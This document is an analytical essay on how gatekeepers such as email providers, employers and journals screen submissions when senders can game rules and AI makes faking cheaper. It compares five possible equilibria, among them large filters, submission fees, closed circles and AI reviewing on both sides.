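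Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that still work when everyone knows them, because secrets leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard filter even when spammers gamed the system only a little. But a gatekeeper needs to know roughly how hard each change is for the sender to make. When that difficulty follows certain patterns, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers a more modest goal, a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

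Keeping the rule secret may also protect less than it used to. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), language models that had not seen the rule gave advice that improved people's scores.

Even a rule that resists gaming can be hard on honest people. Suppose an employer scores applications out of 100, and only people whose honest score is at least 50 are worth interviewing. An interview is worth $20 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $1 of effort to fake. If the threshold is 50, anyone with an honest score between 30 and 50 can profitably fake the rest. The employer can prevent this by raising the threshold to 70, since anyone below 50 would then have to spend more than $20 to reach it. But a good applicant with an honest score of 60 now has to spend $10 faking the other 10 points.

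*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost of this kind to people who deserve to be accepted. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, any rule more accurate than one that ignores gaming also increases the social burden. The employer could compromise with a threshold of 60. Some weak applicants would then get interviews, but the applicant who scored 60 honestly would get one without having to game the score.

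Cheaper faking can make the burden worse. If AI cuts the cost of faking a point to 50 cents, the employer has to raise the threshold to 90 to keep out every weak applicant. The applicant whose honest score is 60 then has to fake 30 points, which costs $15. If faking a point costs less than 40 cents, even a threshold of 100 won't keep out every weak applicant.

The burden also falls unevenly. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Creditworthy black borrowers would therefore have to raise their scores more to meet a higher threshold, and the gap in burden between the groups widens as the threshold rises. A filter that penalises grammatical mistakes would similarly burden people writing in a second language, although AI could help them if the rules allow it.

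Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study how an employer should choose when some applicants can polish an application more easily than others. As that difference grows, the rule that best balances the quality of hires against the burden on applicants comes closer to ignoring the polished material and choosing by credentials and work history. Qian and Yu assume that, among people with similar credentials, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, which is reasonable for surgeons but less so for copywriters.

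Writing cover letters takes the applicants' time rather than the employer's, so an employer may keep asking for them long after they have stopped affecting whom it hires.

### Five possible equilibria

The contest could settle in at least five ways, and a single channel can combine them. Email, for example, has large filters, and many people also keep a private address that they give only to friends.

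| Equilibrium | Real instance | Who decides | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large filters | Gmail and Outlook | Mail providers | Yes, while attacks on different people look alike |
| Costly entry | Economics journals with submission fees | Editors and referees | Mostly, if the cost is money |
| Closed circles of known senders | arXiv's endorsement rule | Established authors, then moderators | Yes, but the circle needs new members |
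| AI on both sides | Peer review at AI conferences | People formally, but models influence them | Only if the models check things that are hard to fake |
| Abandoned channels | Door-to-door selling | Recipients, one by one | Yes |

### A few large filters

Large filters work only when attacks reach many people in a similar form, because the provider uses what it learns from some users' mail to protect the rest. Email meets this condition. MSN was blocking 2.4 billion messages a day by 2005, according to a figure Pavlov and colleagues cite.

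Reshef and Solan's model suggests that this equilibrium reinforces itself. If better filters at the big providers lead spammers to send more, users of small providers with weaker filters get more spam and have another reason to switch to a big one. The remaining providers then decide which emails most people see.

They can also use that power to reduce what spammers gain from reaching the inbox. In late 2009 NetEase, China's largest email provider, with 285 million accounts, started sending any message with an advertising tag in its subject line to a separate folder. Chiao and MacKie-Mason had proposed a similar system in *Using uncensored communication channels to divert spam traffic* (2012). If the people who want to buy look in the folder, advertisers earn less by disguising their messages to reach everybody else. This works only for advertisers with something to sell, so it wouldn't divert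 a fraudster posing as someone's bank.

Tailored fraud is the main threat to this equilibrium because it gives a provider fewer similar messages to learn from. Regulators could also disrupt the equilibrium, but users would probably notice more spam before they noticed any benefit.

### Costly entry

A gatekeeper can charge for entry if it controls the entrance and senders badly want to get in. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged a submission fee. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charged one, compared with only 2% of the bottom 50. An obscure journal that charged would probably lose papers.

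A fee sets a minimum for *c* in the worked example. Even if AI makes papers free to write, the author still pays the journal, so the total cost can't fall by a factor of ten unless the fee was tiny. Fees also let people keep making the decisions. But Fourie points out that authors send rejected papers to lower-ranked journals, so fees reduce the total demand for referees only if authors give up sooner or choose journals that need fewer reports.

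Requiring effort from senders is less stable. Naito expects that if journals limit submissions, authors will use AI to pack more into each one. A journal could then receive the same number of papers and still run out of reviewing time.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) finds a related problem in a model of a journal whose editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is. Ambitious papers used to be hard for weaker researchers to produce. As AI makes them easier, the editor has to demand even more ambitious papers to tell researchers apart, and reviewers have to check more material. Past some point the journal establishes no more reliable knowledge than before, and possibly less, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers then volunteer less time because it achieves less. Charging fees avoids the problem because it gives reviewers nothing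 extra to check, and in a simple version of the model it can restore the ideal outcome. Better preliminary screening can do the same, which is an argument for using a filter if it is accurate.

Whether reviewers are already withdrawing is less clear. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. However, invitations in the data more than doubled, so reviewers may have accepted about as many as before.

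### Closed circles of known senders

A gatekeeper can shut out strangers if the people it already knows supply enough good material and it loses little by missing a good stranger. The extreme case is an email whitelist that rejects everyone who isn't on it. Eaton and colleagues say this is very effective against spam but stops strangers from making contact by email. Plice and colleagues would describe such whitelists and charges for email as capitulation to the spammers, because both would end free and anonymous contact.

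arXiv's endorsement rule is milder. Members of a circle gain little by opening it further, which makes it stable in the short run, but they may also start using it against outsiders. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a venue where review scores determine who may submit in future, and where reviewers compete with the authors they assess. Newcomers are as able as existing members on average but start with no allies and no right to submit. A reviewer who unfairly marks down one rival gains little, because the benefit is spread over all the other competitors. Two reviewers who favour each other's papers keep the benefit to themselves, so alliances are the greater danger.

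A circle that admits nobody eventually runs out of members. Qian and Yu suggest that an employer could admit newcomers by accepting people with strong credentials directly and letting some of the others compete for a few places with submitted work. But in their model, the share of places worth filling by competition shrinks towards zero as applicants differ more in how well they can polish their work.

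### AI on both sides

AI conferences already have models on both the submission and review sides, including AAAI's official AI reviews. A gatekeeper could come to rely on such reviews if they were cheap and good enough. But authors can use similar models to review their own papers before submitting them. The economist Luis Garicano, quoted in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), expects that the AI referee will then "find nothing new".

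If a journal's AI referee checks for wrong calculations and invented references, authors will correct them before submitting, and the journal will get better papers even though the referee finds nothing to report. But if authors can satisfy the referee by changing how a paper reads, almost every paper will pass and the editor will learn nothing from the score. The journal would have to switch models and authors would adapt again, so the contest wouldn't settle.

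Editors would still make the final decision, but whoever supplied the model would influence which papers looked good. The economist Joshua Gans suggests that the editor keep the AI report or show it to only one referee, because referees who all saw it would tend to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that, in the longer term, AI-written papers and reviews may become training material for later AI judges. Nobody has yet traced such a feedback loop from beginning to end.

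Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that science could survive having AI write and review papers, provided that people decide what is worth pursuing. Authors would submit a 1,500-word summary for human reviewers and an appendix of any length for models to check. This would divide the work sensibly, since a model can rerun an analysis more easily than it can judge importance. But producing a fluent 1,500-word summary takes almost no effort, so there could be too many for people to read.

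### Abandoned channels

People may stop paying attention to a channel. This is most likely when they have another way to reach the people they care about and strangers' messages are rarely worth sorting. The Fuller Brush Company, for example, once sold door to door in the United States. Plice and colleagues write that this kind of selling disappeared as housewives took jobs and were no longer home. A salesperson's time was expensive, so the company stopped once few people answered the door.

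Spammers have much less reason to give up. If half the users of an email service left, each message to the other half would cost no more to send and would be just as likely to produce a sale. Pavlov and colleagues cite a figure of 16% for the share of users who had changed their address because of spam. Changing addresses helped those users for a while, but it didn't make spamming everyone else less profitable.

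Reshef and Solan found that, with the values they thought realistic, spammers send more to each remaining user if people with poor filters leave, and less if people with good filters leave. People with poor filters probably leave first, since they receive the most spam.

A channel can fall out of use without anyone deciding to close it. Clarkesworld could reopen submissions after a month because its editor controlled the form and writers were waiting. A channel that millions of people have separately stopped checking is much harder to bring back, because honest senders will have moved elsewhere too.
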